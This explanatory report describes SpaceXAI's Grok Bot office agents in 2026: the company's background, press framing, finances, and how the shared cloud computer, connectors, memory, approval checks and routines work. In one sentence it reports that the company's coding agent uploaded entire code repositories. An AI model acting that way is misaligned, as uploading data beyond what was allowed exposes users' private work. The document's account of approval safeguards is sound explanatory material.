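# Grok Bot compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents in 2026

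## What is Grok Bot, and what is an always-on agent?

On August 11, 2026, SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released Grok Bot, a service that gives each subscriber a group of AI agents for office work. Each agent, or Bot, has a name, a role and its own chat thread. Users assign it jobs by message, such as processing the week's invoices or updating customer records after a sales call. The Bots work on a computer in a data center, where they sign in to ordinary websites and apps, and they keep working after the user shuts the laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold agents for similar work. An early report, TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*, placed Grok Bot in the same category as OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

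SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), limited the Grok Bot beta to three subscriptions: SuperGrok Heavy, a tier of the company's Grok chatbot, and Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, two plans for the coding tool Cursor. Large companies could join a waitlist. Cursor's own announcement, also titled *Introducing Grok Bot*, called the release an "early beta". The app ran on desktop computers and iOS. TNW listed macOS, Windows and Linux, with Android to follow, while Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* listed only macOS and Windows for desktop and gave the lowest price as $120 a month.

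SpaceXAI said Grok Bot began as an internal prototype and became popular across the company. Its examples of finished work come from its own offices. A sales Bot put notes from call transcripts into the customer database and drafted follow-ups. An operations Bot found seats for new hires and processed invoices that arrived in Gmail. An engineering Bot reproduced a bug, filed a ticket and passed the repair to a second Bot. These examples show what the company intended the product to do, but they are weak evidence of how well it worked, because the people vouching for it in the company's post are employees. Constellation Research noted that SpaceX had also given some people on X early access and "not surprisingly landed glowing reviews".

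### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A chatbot lets a person use the model through a chat window. The person types, the model answers, and nothing more happens until the person types again.

An AI agent uses the same kind of model, but a program runs it in a loop and offers it tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. On each pass the model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer, or when the agent reaches a limit on time or cost or an approval step, where a person must agree before it acts.

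Because each result goes back into the loop, an agent can check its work and try again, for example by running a different search when the first returns nothing. The loop also makes errors more serious, because an agent can send an email or change a record by mistake before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it.

SpaceXAI's launch post describes Bots as teammates that remember conversations and "get sharper" with use. In agents generally, this kind of memory is mostly stored text. The program saves notes, preferences and earlier messages, then adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a new job starts, so the model itself need not change.

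### One receipt, two routes

What an agent can do depends on its tools. Most office work happens in other companies' software, which an agent can use in two main ways. The first is through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another without using the screen. A connector is a ready-made link of this kind between an agent and an outside service (SpaceXAI calls its connectors apps, and sometimes plugins). The second way is computer use, in which the agent operates the software on screen by clicking and typing as a person does.

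Suppose a taxi receipt for $42 arrives by email as a PDF, and the user's employer wants it entered in an expenses site. To find the email through a Gmail connector, the model writes a search request with a few words and a date range, and the connector returns the matching messages as text without opening a browser. If the expenses site also has a connector, the rest works much the same way. The model fills in a few named fields (amount, currency, date, merchant, category, file), the connector passes them to the site's API, and the site returns either a record number for the new expense or an error that identifies the faulty field.

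If the expenses site has no connector, the agent opens the site in a browser, and the program takes a screenshot and gives it to the model. The model produces an action, such as a click on "New expense". The program performs the click, takes another screenshot, and repeats the cycle as the agent clicks on the amount box, types 42.00, opens the calendar, pages back to the right month, picks a category from a menu, uploads the PDF, presses the button, and looks for a confirmation. One request has become a dozen or more small steps, and each can fail. A cookie banner may cover the button. The site may expect the day before the month. A confirmation message may vanish before the next screenshot, so the agent has to work out whether the expense went through, and entering the receipt again could create a duplicate.

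OpenAI and Anthropic also offer computer use. OpenAI provides a tool that developers can connect to a browser or desktop, which takes in screenshots and returns actions. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says Claude may click and type when it has no connector or other tool for the job. SpaceXAI gives users similar advice in *Use the computer and apps*, which, as of November 2026, describes connectors as "more reliable than clicking through a website when one exists".

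That advice qualifies some press coverage, such as TNW's report that the selling point was agents that work through screens rather than APIs. Cursor's launch announcement puts connectors first, where they exist, "and computer use everywhere else". For the taxi receipt, a Bot would probably read the email through a connector and use the screen only for the expenses site.

The browser fallback still matters a good deal, because plenty of business websites have no API that a customer can use, and a connector often covers only part of a service. According to SpaceXAI's November documentation, the Google Calendar connector can create a meeting but cannot change the settings of its video call, and the connector for Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, can read data but not change it. A person can make both kinds of change in a browser, so an agent with a browser can at least attempt them. SpaceXAI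 was advertising this ability in August when it wrote that Bots could work on "platforms with no clean API or MCP".

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for building connectors that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Without a standard, every AI company would have to write its own link to every service. With MCP, the owner of the expenses site, or anyone else with access to its API, writes one small program, called an MCP server, that any agent following the standard can use. The server sends the agent a list of available operations, with a description of each and the fields it needs. The model picks an operation and fills in the fields, and the server passes the request to the site. Anthropic runs one directory of MCP connectors for its chat, coding and office products. By November 2026, a Bot could add an MCP server from outside SpaceXAI's catalog if the user supplied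 its web address. Because rivals can use many of the same connectors, a long list of them is a smaller advantage for any one company than it may look.

### What "always-on" adds

Computer use can take place on the user's own machine instead of one in a data center. Anthropic's help page describes Claude using a desktop program to open apps and click on the user's Mac or Windows computer. An agent that works this way depends on that computer, so if a laptop goes to sleep while the agent is filling in an expenses form, the form is left unfinished.

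Grok Bot runs the agent on a cloud computer, a machine in the provider's data center where the agent has a browser, files and a terminal (a window for typed commands). The machine keeps its files and logins between jobs. SpaceXAI treats it as separate from the user's own computer, where a Bot can run commands only if the user has turned that option on and approves. Running in the cloud makes the agent always-on, meaning it can start or continue work when the user's device is off and no chat is open.

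Continuing work is simpler than starting it. A user can send the taxi receipt to a Bot from a desk, shut the computer, and pick up the same thread on a phone later. Starting work takes some preparation. According to Cursor's announcement, a user first asks a Bot to follow along while they do a task once. The Bot saves the steps as a routine, which it can repeat on request or on a schedule. A routine could file every taxi receipt on Friday evening without a new request each week, which a chatbot that only answers messages cannot do, however good its model is.

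The model in an always-on agent runs only when a message, a schedule or an event starts it. According to SpaceXAI's later documentation, a Bot can have its own email address, but it acts on a new message there only if the user has set up a routine that watches for it. The Bot also hands the computer back to the user for steps that need a person, such as a passkey or an approval on another device, according to the same documentation. If the expenses site requires one of these at two in the morning, the job waits until the user wakes up.

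SpaceXAI also claimed at launch that Bots become more proactive over time and start work before the user asks. It supported this claim with testimony from its staff. One salesperson said he was two to three times as efficient because he no longer checked what the Bot did. His account shows that he trusted the Bot but doesn't establish how often it was right.

The idea of an always-on agent was already popular when Grok Bot appeared, largely because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that spread very fast in January and February 2026. OpenClaw is self-hosted, so users install it on their own machine, leave that machine running, and send the agent instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. They also have to set it up and secure it themselves, which a hosted service does for them. Constellation Research accordingly described Grok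 Bot as resembling "a user friendly OpenClaw".

### Who makes Grok Bot

Grok Bot is named after Musk's chatbot, but much of it comes from Cursor, which SpaceX did not yet own on launch day.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build an AI that, according to Fortune (2026), was "truth seeking" and had a rebellious streak. Its main product was Grok. On February 2, 2026, he announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) said the deal would create a company worth $1.25 trillion. The name changed in stages, and accounts date the change differently. Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and it was rebranded as SpaceXAI in July, about a month before Grok Bot.

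Cursor is an AI coding assistant that the San Francisco startup Anysphere has offered since 2023. SpaceX announced in April 2026 that it had the right either to buy the startup or to pay it $10 billion for joint work. In June, the week after its own stock market debut, SpaceX chose to buy. WTOP (2026) reported that SpaceX would pay $60 billion, entirely in stock, and that the deal was expected to close in the third quarter.

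Reports also conflict on when the purchase closed. InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* says the launch came shortly after the closing. But Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) cites a regulatory filing that dates the closing to August 14, three days after Grok Bot came out. The two companies were already working together by then. According to TNW's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, they began a partnership on training models in April, which led to Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on August 12. Constellation Research called Grok Bot apparently the first product of the combination, which is accurate if the models aren't counted.

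Cursor gave Grok Bot more than access to its subscribers. In July, TNW reported that Cursor was building a general-purpose office agent codenamed Sand. Grok Bot used Cursor's sign-in system from the start, and it runs in Cursor's cloud, according to the end-of-October 2026 version of *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, Cursor's guide for administrators. According to the same guide, the system on Grok Bot's computers reserves all setting names that begin with "SAND_" for its own use. Sand very likely became Grok Bot, although neither company's launch announcement mentions it.

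The company that launched Grok Bot as SpaceXAI has since changed its name again, to SpaceXSI. Musk announced the change in a post on October 4, 2026, after President Donald Trump had pushed for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, noted that Musk had folded xAI into SpaceX only months earlier. The company's website and legal terms adopted the new name during October, with SpaceX Super Intelligence as the full form.

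## Why did the press call Grok Bot a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic?

Most news stories about the launch compared Grok Bot with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and much of that framing goes back to a single Bloomberg story. Bloomberg said that Musk's company had fallen behind in AI agents and wanted to catch up, which is a weaker claim than "challenge" suggests. There is good evidence that the company was behind, although most of it concerns coding, not office work. The rivalry was also more complicated than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic had agreed in May to pay SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month for computing power.

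### One story in three languages

NDTV's *SpaceXAI Unveils Grok Bot To Work Like A Team Of AI Agents*, a syndicated copy of the Bloomberg story, describes Grok Bot as the latest bid to "keep pace with Anthropic PBC and OpenAI" and as part of Musk's attempt to catch up after "slipping behind in the fast-growing market for AI agents". In support, it lists the company's first coding agent in May, the Grok 4.5 model and the agreement to buy Cursor. It doesn't compare features or name any office agents from either rival.

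CNN Chile's *Grok Bot* credits Bloomberg once, for its description of the product, but follows the Bloomberg text closely almost throughout, even keeping the formal company name "Anthropic PBC", which few general news outlets use. Its main addition is a quotation from SpaceXAI's launch post. But its headline says SpaceXAI presented Grok Bot "to compete with" OpenAI and Anthropic, which goes a little further than keeping pace.

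*马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, by 龙 at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, credits Bloomberg three times and repeats its account of a company catching up, but has more reporting of its own. It cites a post in which Musk promised to widen the test after fixing basic problems and releasing Grok 4.6. It also collects reactions from X, where posts about the launch had drawn more than nine million views. One user asked whether Grok Bot was the same as ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork, which 龙 took as a sign of wider doubt about how much AI agents differ.

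These three stories therefore amount to one judgment of the competition, Bloomberg's. The launch story in TNW (The Next Web) called the product Musk's answer to "having fallen behind in agents" without crediting Bloomberg, but it includes several of the same details, such as a meeting between OpenAI's Sam Altman and lawmakers in Washington, so it probably isn't a fully independent opinion on that point. TNW did add a comparison with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, which Bloomberg left out. It also questioned whether users should trust Musk's company with their passwords, given that its coding agent had uploaded entire code repositories.

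The Verge made a similar comparison in *Grok is now an AI ‘teammate’ you can assign work*, but its list of rivals also included Copilot Tasks, Microsoft's agent for office work.

InfoQ, which writes for software developers, distinguished Grok Bot from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which mainly write software and run in a terminal. It put Grok Bot closer to general-purpose agents that work across many applications. The distinction matters for Bloomberg's argument because a company can be behind in coding agents without being as far behind in agents that process invoices. InfoQ also quoted an enthusiastic user who had switched to Grok Bot from OpenClaw and a model running on their own machine, rather than from an OpenAI or Anthropic subscription.

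### What the company itself claimed

In its launch post, SpaceXAI named no rival but contrasted Grok Bot with other AI tools, which it said may require users to build workflows before they can hand over a task. An employee on the product team said that most AI "gets you almost there" and that Grok Bot finishes the job in the tool a person would have used. The company also said that Bots pass information to each other, so the user doesn't have to move it between chats.

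These claims of superiority are hard to test because the competitors are unnamed. "Other AI tools" could mean Claude Cowork, an older automation service or a plain chatbot. Constellation Research read the pitch as a bet that an easy interface and several Bots working in parallel under a manager would set the product apart.

The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic therefore came from reporters. It was reasonable, because Musk and his managers had been comparing their work with Anthropic's for months. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Opus is a line of Anthropic's Claude models, and tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

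### Was Musk's company behind?

xAI was behind in coding, by Musk's own account. The first public evidence came from inside the company in April, when Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that xAI had spent months urging businesses to use Grok for coding while some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt it and found it less effective than rival tools. Some xAI staff used Claude instead. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't establish how many employees did this. Still, engineers at an AI company have every reason to use their company's own product if it is good enough.

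The company's first coding agent, Grok Build, followed in May as an early test for paying subscribers. The Star's *Musk’s xAI unveils first coding agent in bid to rival Anthropic*, another syndicated Bloomberg story, reported that Musk had admitted his firm had fallen behind in coding, and that xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, had urged staff to match Claude's performance across tasks, calling this a "near-term goal". Musk's admission is better evidence than a reporter's impression because he was preparing to sell shares in the parent company and had little to gain from understating its position. The story also described xAI as in the middle of a rebuild. All of its founding members except Musk had left, the company had laid off staff, and two senior engineers had recently gone, one about two months after joining.

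By SpaceXAI's account, Grok 4.5 narrowed the gap, outperforming comparable models on engineering and knowledge work. In a July column for The Information, a technology news site, Martin Peers welcomed the model and a new tool for building telephone agents as products of real value to businesses, but wrote that SpaceX was "late to the party on both fronts".

None of this directly measures office agents. The best evidence on those is the order of release. Anthropic already had Claude Cowork on the desktop and extended it to phones and the web on July 7. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9. SpaceXAI came last, but only 33 days after OpenAI, when it released Grok Bot as a beta for people on a few expensive plans. The order of release doesn't show which product does the work better.

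SpaceX had another office project under way, called Macrohard. The June version of its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes Macrohard as a platform of agents, being developed with Tesla, that would be able to operate computers and fully imitate digital work. But the office agent that reached customers in August seems to have come from Cursor.

### Project Sand

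The public learned of Sand, Cursor's office agent, on July 9, the day ChatGPT Work launched. PYMNTS's *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* summarized a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Cursor intended the agent to compete with Cowork and ChatGPT Work. The press was therefore already describing Sand as a challenger a month before Grok Bot had a public name.

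The Next Web's *Cursor is building a Claude Cowork rival* reported that Sand would answer emails and texts, work on spreadsheets and organize documents, and could also do some engineering tasks. It would be Cursor's first product for ordinary office workers. Development reportedly began in April, the month Cursor started renting computing power from Musk's company, and internal testing began in late June. Cursor had not promised a public launch.

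Cursor was already testing Sand when OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, so Sand can't have started as a response to that product. It is more plausible that Sand was modeled on Cowork.

The earlier evidence that Sand became Grok Bot was circumstantial. 龙 gave more direct evidence, citing The Information's report that Cursor had tested the product internally under the name Sand. Cursor had also told employees about the Grok Bot brand and said that more of its products might come under the Grok name.

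Cursor's customers were as useful to Musk as its software. According to The Next Web, nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 used Cursor, and its annualized revenue had reached about $4 billion by early June, roughly double the February figure. An office agent from Cursor could bring Grok to the finance and marketing staff of companies whose programmers already used Cursor every day. That would be much easier than persuading banks and investment firms to adopt Grok from scratch, as xAI had been trying to do.

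The same article pointed out that many companies had chosen Cursor because it was neutral and let them send each task to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Cursor itself. It added that under SpaceX, Grok would lose revenue whenever a task went to a rival's model. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the choice of models "remains central to the product", but The Next Web noted that no contract would require the new owner to keep offering that choice.

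### Pressure from shareholders

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June at $135 each. On August 4, a week before the launch, they closed at $125.33, then fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading once the company published its first quarterly results. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) linked the weak price to investors waiting for Musk to deliver advances in AI. The results beat expectations, but Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that they failed to win over a skeptical market.

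The main worry was spending. SpaceX put $15.8 billion into AI infrastructure in the second quarter, out of $18.4 billion in total capital spending, SpaceQ reported. The AI division brought in $2.56 billion of revenue that quarter, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, and Barchart put its loss at $1.26 billion. The division's revenue had more than tripled in a year, and in *SpaceX postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, Patra and Kapadia (2026) called AI the company's fastest-growing business. SpaceX projected that total company sales would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by December.

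The SpaceX prospectus helps explain why an office agent mattered so much to this plan. The company estimated that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, though it warned that the estimate may prove inaccurate. AI applications for businesses made up $22.7 trillion of that, or about 80%, while rockets and satellite internet together made up about $2 trillion. SpaceX had asked investors to value it largely on a market in which it had little to sell, and Grok Bot was one of the first products it could point to.

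### Anthropic as a SpaceX customer

On May 6, about three months before Grok Bot appeared, Anthropic agreed to rent a SpaceX data center. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives the same number of chips and says Anthropic planned to use them for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid plans for individuals. Anthropic raised several usage limits the same day.

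Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic before this. He said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because his company had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Ji in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

By the June prospectus, the arrangement had expanded from Colossus 1 to about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. The monthly fee therefore covers both sites. Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

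These sums are large compared with anything Grok Bot could earn at first. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the AI division's revenue for the second quarter of 2026. At $120 a month, the lowest price Constellation Research gave for access to Grok Bot, SpaceX would need over ten million subscribers to bring in as much. Because the lease payments began in the same quarter that the division's revenue jumped, its growth is also a poor measure of how well Grok was selling.

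SpaceX could still compete with Anthropic while renting computing capacity to it. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both companies' models and could take back what it rented out if it needed to. But in August it was renting out machines that helped Anthropic serve the kind of customer Grok Bot was meant to attract. By October, Anthropic was also a supplier to SpaceX. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported Musk's statement that month that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

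## How do Grok Bot's cloud computer and teams of Bots work?

The rest of the system stays the same whichever company's model Grok Bot uses for a task. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, but each Bot has its own role, conversation, memory and routines. An automatic check determines whether an action can go ahead or needs the user's consent.

This hypothetical example, based on documented features, shows how these parts work together. A small company receives its suppliers' invoices by email. Each Friday, a Bot collects the week's invoices, enters them in an accounting site that has no API, and asks before paying any of them.

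### One computer for each user

Press coverage in August often described each Bot as having its own computer. InfoQ described agents that operate on "dedicated cloud computers". SpaceXAI is partly responsible for the confusion. Its launch-period documentation states that "each Bot runs on a persistent cloud VM" (a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on part of a larger one), but a few lines later it describes all the Bots as sharing one computer. SpaceXAI's September post *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) again describes each Bot as having its own.

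Each user's Bots share one cloud computer. The launch post says that "Bots share a computer of their own in the cloud", and Cursor's guide for administrators describes one small virtual machine per user, isolated from everyone else's. *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes, 2026), an independent guide from August, also warns that users do not get a virtual machine for every Bot. The phrase "its own computer" is probably meant as a contrast with the user's laptop, since the September post discusses the subject under the heading "Their computer, not yours".

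Each Bot has its own screen, so several Bots can click through websites at the same time, although each can run only one such task at once. The Bots share files, browser logins and any credentials saved for the command line. If the user signs in to the accounting site for the invoice Bot, a marketing Bot can open the same site already signed in. Bots can also read a PDF that another Bot has saved.

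Because a user's Bots share a computer, they can easily pass work to each other, but using a second Bot for a task doesn't keep its files or credentials from the first. SpaceXAI tells users not to put a file or credential on the computer if any of their Bots shouldn't use it.

### Giving a Bot a role

A user creates a Bot by giving it a name, a picture and a first message that describes its job. Daily Dose of Data Science, in an August guide, calls a Bot "closer to a saved role with its own memory" than to a separate program. Creating one doesn't set up a new machine or train a new model.

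An earlier edition of SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots* recommends a new Bot when the work has its own goal, tools, working style, limits or schedule. "Expense Manager" is therefore a good job for a Bot, unlike "General Helper", which gives the Bot less guidance and makes its saved context harder to reuse. For the Friday job, the user might create a Bot named Invoices and tell it to collect supplier invoices from Gmail, enter them in the accounting site, and never pay anything without asking.

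In the earlier edition of *Create and manage Bots*, each Bot had a written description for permanent rules, while one-off instructions went in the chat. By the November edition, personal Bots no longer had a description, and lasting rules went into memory. SpaceXAI used to tell users to put safety boundaries in the description, and now tells them to back those boundaries with approval rules "rather than memory alone". The new advice is better, because a rule in a description or a memory is only text in the model's input, and a model can fail to follow it.

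### Signing in and choosing a route

The Invoices Bot needs access to Gmail and to the accounting site, and the two work differently.

To connect a Bot to Gmail, the user picks the Gmail connector from a catalog and signs in on Google's page. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026), an account of five days with the product, describes the same process for X, with no need to edit code or paste API credentials. McAteer also connected Freshdesk, a customer support service, and set up a Bot that checked for new tickets every fifteen minutes. A connector has only the permissions of the account it is signed in to. According to SpaceXAI's November documentation, a Bot cannot edit a spreadsheet that the user can only view, and a message sent through the Slack connector appears under the user's name.

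The accounting site has no connector, so the login happens in the cloud computer's browser. In the earlier documentation, the Bot stops at the login page, and the user opens the cloud computer, types the password and any two-factor code, and hands control back. By November, a Bot could fill in a saved login without exposing the password to the model. It still needed the user for passkeys, single sign-on, and any CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) that it couldn't get past.

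The browser stays signed in afterward, so the Bot can usually start right away the next Friday. But websites can end sessions, and some refuse traffic from data centers. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, from November, describes a setting for sites that refuse such traffic, which sends the Bot's web traffic through the user's own computer. That computer presumably has to be on for this to work, in which case the Bot is no longer always on for those sites.

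When a service has an API but no connector, a Bot can send requests from its command line if the user supplies a key. Copes recommends an API or a command-line program for repeated work and keeps the browser for visual tasks. By November, a Bot that reached the login page of a site with a connector would use the connector instead, or offer to set it up. For the accounting site in the example, the Bot has to use the browser.

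### What lasts between jobs

A Bot's state is spread over several places, and different things last for different lengths of time. The table follows SpaceXAI's November documentation.

| What | Which Bots can use it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The Bot it belongs to | Deleting the Bot |
| Memory | The Bot that saved it, apart from a few shared facts such as the user's name and time zone | Asking the Bot to forget something, or deleting the Bot |
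| Routines | The Bot that owns them | Deleting the routine or the Bot |
| Files in the shared workspace | All | Deleting the files; a computer reset can also lose very recent changes |
| Website logins | All | Signing out, or the site ending the session |
| Connector logins | All | Removing the connector |
| Programs a Bot has installed | All | Rebuilding the computer, which some updates do |

Conversations are stored outside the cloud computer, so they remain even if a Bot deletes every file on it. Files are safest in the /workspace folder. SpaceXAI warns users to treat temporary folders as replaceable, so the Invoices Bot should save its PDFs in /workspace.

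A Bot's memory holds preferences, standing rules, facts about the user and a dated log of past work. The Bot adds to it without asking, and not every addition appears in the chat. No screen lists what a personal Bot has stored, so the user has to ask the Bot. This is a weak check because the answer comes from the same model that selected what to save.

Remembering that one supplier bills in euros might help the Invoices Bot. But it shouldn't rely on its memory of which invoices the company has paid, because a colleague could pay one by hand. SpaceXAI tells users to keep facts that change in the system they come from, so the Bot should check the accounting site each time.

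If the user deletes the Invoices Bot, its conversation, memory and routines are deleted too, but the PDFs stay on the computer and the browser stays signed in to the accounting site. The remaining Bots can still use the PDFs and the signed-in account.

### Stopping for approval

Before a Bot runs a command, uses a connector or clicks on something, a feature called Auto Review checks the action. Most actions go ahead. As of November, when an action needs the user's consent, the Bot posts a card in the chat showing the proposed action and its details, according to SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. The user can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the Bot doesn't try that action again until the user sends another message.

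Users can also write rules in plain words, such as "Ask first before paying an invoice". If one rule allows an action and another requires asking first, the rule that requires asking applies. Auto Review counts only the user's own messages as requests, so an email that demands immediate payment doesn't authorize one. But Auto Review relies on a model and can misjudge an action, and SpaceXAI says it should be used alongside other limits on access, not instead of them.

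An approval card waits indefinitely if the work began with a chat message, but if a routine began it, as in the Friday job, the card expires after 30 minutes and the Bot does nothing. An earlier version of SpaceXAI's documentation, *Manage and protect*, gave the limit as about ten minutes. If a routine tried to pay invoices while the user was at lunch, the card would probably expire before the user answered.

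A simple way around this is to end the routine before the payment. The Bot enters the invoices and posts a list of those that are due. When the user replies, perhaps on Monday, the payment becomes a request made in the chat, and its card waits. SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines* gives users similar general advice, to automate preparation before execution.

### Reporting back

Results arrive in the Bot's chat, along with a record of events such as a new routine or a message to another Bot. Some results appear as cards, such as a drafted email with a send button. The Bot's picture moves differently depending on whether the Bot is busy, waiting or stuck, and hovering over the picture shows the current action. Users can also open a live view of the Bot's screen. As of November, the phone app also listed each routine's recent runs, with a reason for any failure.

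### Teaching by demonstration

The launch post used "routine" to mean the steps saved from a demonstration, but the documentation distinguishes skills from routines. A skill is a set of instructions for a task, and all of a user's Bots can share it. A routine sets when one Bot does the task. Copes made the same distinction in August.

According to the November documentation, the user opens the Bot's computer, chooses "Teach a task", describes the intended result, and does the job once in the browser. The recording captures the screen for up to ten minutes, without sound, and Grok Bot turns it into a draft skill for the user to correct and test. SpaceXAI was still releasing the feature gradually, and a user without it could ask the Bot to write a skill from instructions and a finished task.

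A demonstration records what the user did but not always why. Suppose the user enters a $380 invoice from a printing company and files it under "Marketing". The recording doesn't show whether everything from that printer belongs under Marketing or only this job. It also doesn't show how to handle a credit note or a second copy of an invoice the company has already paid. SpaceXAI therefore tells users to add decision rules, instructions for failures, and the points where the Bot must ask the user.

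The company's manual recommends testing a workflow again whenever a website, app or source format changes. The salesperson in the company's launch post was less cautious, trusting a workflow he had shown once "to run forever".

### Routines

A routine can start on a schedule or in response to an event. The September post lists a new message in a Slack channel as one such event. By November, an email to a Bot's own address could also start a routine, so the company in the example could have suppliers email invoices directly to the Bot, which would process each one as it arrived.

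As of November, scheduled runs had to be at least five minutes apart, and a Bot could have up to 50 routines. A new routine first runs at its next scheduled time. The app may offer a button to test it sooner, but the test carries out the routine's actions for real. Testing the Friday routine on real invoices would create real entries in the accounts, so it is safer to start with one harmless invoice.

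Every run also uses part of the subscription's allowance, and SpaceXAI warns that an hourly routine can use a week's allowance in a day. If the user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep the routines running and pause them if it gets no reply.

### The Friday invoices, step by step

By now the user has connected Gmail, signed in to the accounting site and corrected the skill. The routine is scheduled for Fridays at 10 a.m., when someone is usually at a desk.

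1. The schedule starts the Invoices Bot with the routine's instructions and the saved skill.
2. The Bot searches the week's email through the Gmail connector and saves the invoices to a folder in the workspace. If the connector can't fetch an attachment, the Bot can open Gmail in the browser.
3. The Bot opens the accounting site. If the site demands a login step that only a person can complete, the Bot asks the user to take over.
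4. For each invoice, the Bot first searches the site for the invoice number. If it finds no match, it types in the supplier, number, amount and due date, uploads the PDF, and looks for confirmation that the site saved the entry.
5. The Bot posts a summary in the chat. It might have entered nine invoices, skipped one duplicate and failed to read one scan. Three invoices, worth $2,140 in total, are due the following week, and the Bot asks whether to pay them. The routine ends here.
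6. The user replies that the Bot should pay two of the three. The Bot opens the payment page, and the "Ask first" rule produces a card for each payment. The Bot pays when the user allows it.

The search in step 4 protects against duplicates. If the computer loses its connection after the sixth invoice, the user can run the job again without entering the first six twice. Programmers call such a task idempotent, and SpaceXAI recommends making routines idempotent.

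The last step would need more care if the company paid by card. As of November, a Bot could fill in a saved card at checkout without separate approval each time. SpaceXAI advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save their card.

### Several Bots and a chief of staff

The invoice job needs only one Bot. SpaceXAI advises making one Bot responsible for a whole outcome and adding another only for a lasting specialist role.

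Suppose the company already has a Purchasing Bot that tracks deliveries. Before Invoices lists a bill for forty chairs as ready to pay, it can message Purchasing to ask whether the chairs arrived. Each Bot has its own memory, so Invoices can get this information only by asking or by finding it in a shared file.

A group chat puts several Bots in one conversation with the user. Cursor recommends it when the Bots need "one shared outcome and visible handoffs". SpaceXAI's example is a website launch in which a coordinator assigns work to a content editor and an analytics reviewer. The September post gives practical limits of about six Bots per group and 50 per account. Bots in a group read what the others write, but not their memories. But as of November, a Bot in a group could use something the user had told it in private, unless the user had asked it not to.

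SpaceXAI employees often ran several Bots under one they called the chief of staff. The user talks mainly to this Bot, which passes work to specialists for the inbox, expenses or recruiting and collects their results. Users with many Bots started this practice, and by November Grok Bot had a built-in version called the primary Bot, which checks in with the user and coordinates the other Bots. In a sample exchange in SpaceXAI's *Get started*, the primary Bot reports that a meeting has moved and that four drafted replies need the user's approval.

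The chief of staff coordinates the other Bots but doesn't necessarily check their work. If the Invoices Bot reports nine entries but the accounting site has only eight, the chief of staff will probably pass on the wrong number unless its instructions include checking the site.

McAteer also had a Bot delegate work to other agents, including competitors'. His "Agentic Engineer" sent design work to Anthropic's Claude Code, debugging to OpenAI's Codex, and simpler jobs to SpaceXAI's own Grok Build. He had another Bot install Claude Code on the cloud computer. This worked because a Bot has a command line and can run ordinary programs.

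### SpaceXAI's reasons for the design

In its September post, SpaceXAI writes that people open a chat to solve a problem and rarely go back beyond their five most recent chats. It argues that a chat history suits single questions but makes little sense for an agent that is supposed to remember past work and take responsibility for a job. The app's sidebar therefore lists Bots instead of old conversations.

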